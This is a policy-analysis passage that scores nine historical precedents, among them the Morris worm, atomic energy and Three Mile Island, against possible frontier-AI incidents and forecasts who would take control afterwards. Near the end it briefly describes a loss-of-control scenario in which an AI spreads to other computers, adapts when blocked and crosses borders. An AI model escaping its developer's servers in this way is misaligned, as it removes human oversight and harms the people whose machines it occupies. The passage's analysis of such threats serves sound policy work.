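By 1991 the Energy Department and the military network had their own teams, according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). Other governments later copied the idea. Criminal law changed more slowly. No federal statute dealt specifically with worms, so prosecutors had to rely on an untested 1986 act, under which a jury convicted Morris in 1990. By then the worm had prompted researchers to take security seriously, according to PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony*. Dozens of cybercrime laws have followed, but the World Economic Forum's *30 years ago the world's first cyberattack set the stage* (2018) doubts that they have reduced the number or severity of attacks,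 partly because the problem is global.

The worm looks a lot like the AI break-ins of 2026. In both cases an experiment got into strangers' computers, often through weak passwords, and did little lasting damage. Nobody in government was in charge either time. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (2023) has already repeated its response to the worm by announcing an AI Security Incident Response Team in November 2023, before any of these incidents. Even so, OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what happened in the July attack by comparing evidence themselves.

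RAND (2026) warned in July that damaging AI incidents could become a lasting feature of life as agents spread through the economy. If they do, the Morris worm may be a better guide than any single disaster, because internet security improved through a long run of attacks that each led to modest changes.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, uses internet worms as its main example. They point out people defended themselves with faster patching, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. They admit the change was painful and that government help might have reduced the damage.

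### Nine precedents scored

The table below scores nine cases from 0 to 2 for how closely they resemble frontier AI at the end of 2026 on five features. The rules for each feature are:

- No prior regulator: 2 if no public body could set safety rules, 1 if the power was partial or split, 0 if a domain regulator existed.
- Few private developers: 2 if a handful of private firms built the technology for themselves, 1 if there were many firms or they worked for the state, 0 if public bodies did the work.
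- Rivals abroad: 2 if rival states were building the same thing, 1 if other countries mattered in a smaller way, 0 if the government could deal with the danger at home.
- Harm hard to trace: 2 if both the technology and the responsible party stayed in doubt for years, 1 if only the party did, 0 if people knew both within days.
- Military value: 2 if the technology could decide a war, 1 if it had some military use or origin, 0 otherwise.

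The last two columns give two of the five features double weight.

| Case | No regulator | Few firms | Rivals | Hard to trace | Military | Total (of 10) | No regulator and rivals doubled (of 14) | No regulator and tracing doubled (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Morris worm | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
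| 9/11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Anthrax letters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Steamboat boilers | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Chernobyl | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Three Mile Island | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Deepwater Horizon | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These scores are judgements, and a reasonable person could score several differently. The worm gets 0 for tracing because newspapers named Morris within days, although nobody ever established how many machines the worm infected. The two reactor accidents get 1 for military value because civilian reactors grew out of bomb programmes. COVID-19 gets 1 for the lack of a regulator because American funding agencies reviewed some risky virus research but could not forbid it elsewhere.

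Doubling the weights for a missing regulator and for foreign rivals is a sensible first test, since those two features seem to weaken forecasts of quick, strict and effective control. This keeps the top three in the same order and reorders some of the others. Doubling the weights for a missing regulator and for tracing instead produces a three-way tie for first. Across all ten possible pairs of the five features, atomic energy leads or ties for first, while Three Mile Island, 9/11 and Deepwater Horizon never do better than a tie for third.

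Atomic energy's lead is still fragile. In 1946 the Army ran the whole programme and the firms were its contractors, so one could fairly argue that neither feature resembles AI at all. Scoring both at 0 would lower its total to 4, putting it behind the worm and level with COVID-19.

The famous disasters also score badly partly because of how the test is built. Four of the five features are ones on which critics already say these disasters differ from a frontier AI incident. A table that scored public dread, or whether people had a company to blame, would rank Three Mile Island much higher.

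The bigger problem is that a high total score doesn't make a precedent good for forecasting. The government took over atomic energy after the war largely because it already owned nearly everything involved, and the table doesn't score ownership. AI firms own their models, so atomic energy, the highest-scoring case, is a poor guide to who would control AI after a disaster. Deepwater Horizon has the lowest score, yet it is the clearest example of a government that had to rely on the company that caused the emergency. The precedent has to suit both the kind of incident and the prediction being made.

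### Who would end up in charge

Three Mile Island is the best precedent for a developer's accident that frightens the public for days. The utility's owners kept their other reactor, the NRC became stricter, and the industry set up an inspectorate. By analogy, the AI firms would stay in charge of their models, with public inspectors watching them.

The forecast needs one correction, because the NRC already existed when the Three Mile Island accident happened. After an AI accident, a law might come years before competent inspectors, as it did with steamboats, and the firms would mostly supervise themselves in the meantime. If the accident alarms specialists but hardly anyone else, the Morris worm is a better precedent, and it suggests the result would be a public coordinator without powers.

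If a terrorist misuses AI, the best precedent depends on how the attacker got the model. If the attacker used a company's own service, 9/11 is the closest case. After the attacks, the government took over the checkpoints that the hijackers had passed through and left the airlines to run everything else. The equivalent for AI would be federal control over who may use the most capable models, run by a security department. The kill switch bill is already a step in that direction, since it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

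If the attacker used a downloaded open-weight model or worked inside a laboratory, the anthrax letters are a better precedent. As in 2002, the Justice Department might vet the people officials can find, whether or not that would have stopped the attacker.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe two other cases that suggest the first rules after an attack would be too broad. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first version would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also used export controls to restrict encryption software, until court rulings and policy changes removed most of the restrictions. Those controls are probably the closest legal precedent for the June order against Anthropic, since officials in both cases applied export law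 to software that many Americans wanted to use.

Loss of control has two good precedents, depending on where the AI is running. While the AI is still on its developer's servers, the situation resembles Deepwater Horizon, because officials would give the orders and the developer's engineers would do the work.

If an AI spread to other people's computers, the Morris worm would be the better guide. Nobody would be in charge at first, and whoever ran the affected machines would have to clean them up with the help of outside experts. But the 1988 clean-up took two days because the worm was a fixed program, and one set of repairs worked everywhere. An AI agent can change its methods when something blocks it, so two days is not a reliable estimate for cleaning up after one.

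If the runaway system reached other countries, governments would probably agree, as they did after Chernobyl, to warn each other and to leave each government in charge at home. Atomic energy in 1946 would be a relevant precedent only if the incident convinced leaders that the system could decide a war.

None of the nine cases fits slow harm, for which leaded petrol is a closer precedent. The EPA started to cut the lead in petrol only in the 1970s, about half a century after leaded petrol went on sale. Experts interviewed by Anderson-Samways and colleagues noted that many EPA rules deal with uncertain risks, such as pollutants that may cause cancer. This makes the EPA a useful model for regulating harms that show up only in statistics.

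Here Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works best. Existing agencies and the courts would each handle the part they already knew, so a medical regulator might deal with a chatbot's bad health advice, and nobody would be in charge of AI as a whole. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have made clearer that resilience, by which they mean the ability to absorb and recover from harm, matters for diffuse risks as well as for catastrophes. This approach may be the best anyone can do when the cause is in dispute, but COVID-19 suggests it will be slow.

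Some dangers involve neither an accident nor misuse. An article in Lawfare gives the example of AI making nuclear deterrence less stable, which could happen even if every system worked as intended. The best precedent for such dangers is probably the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow each kept control of their own weapons and agreed to set up a hotline.
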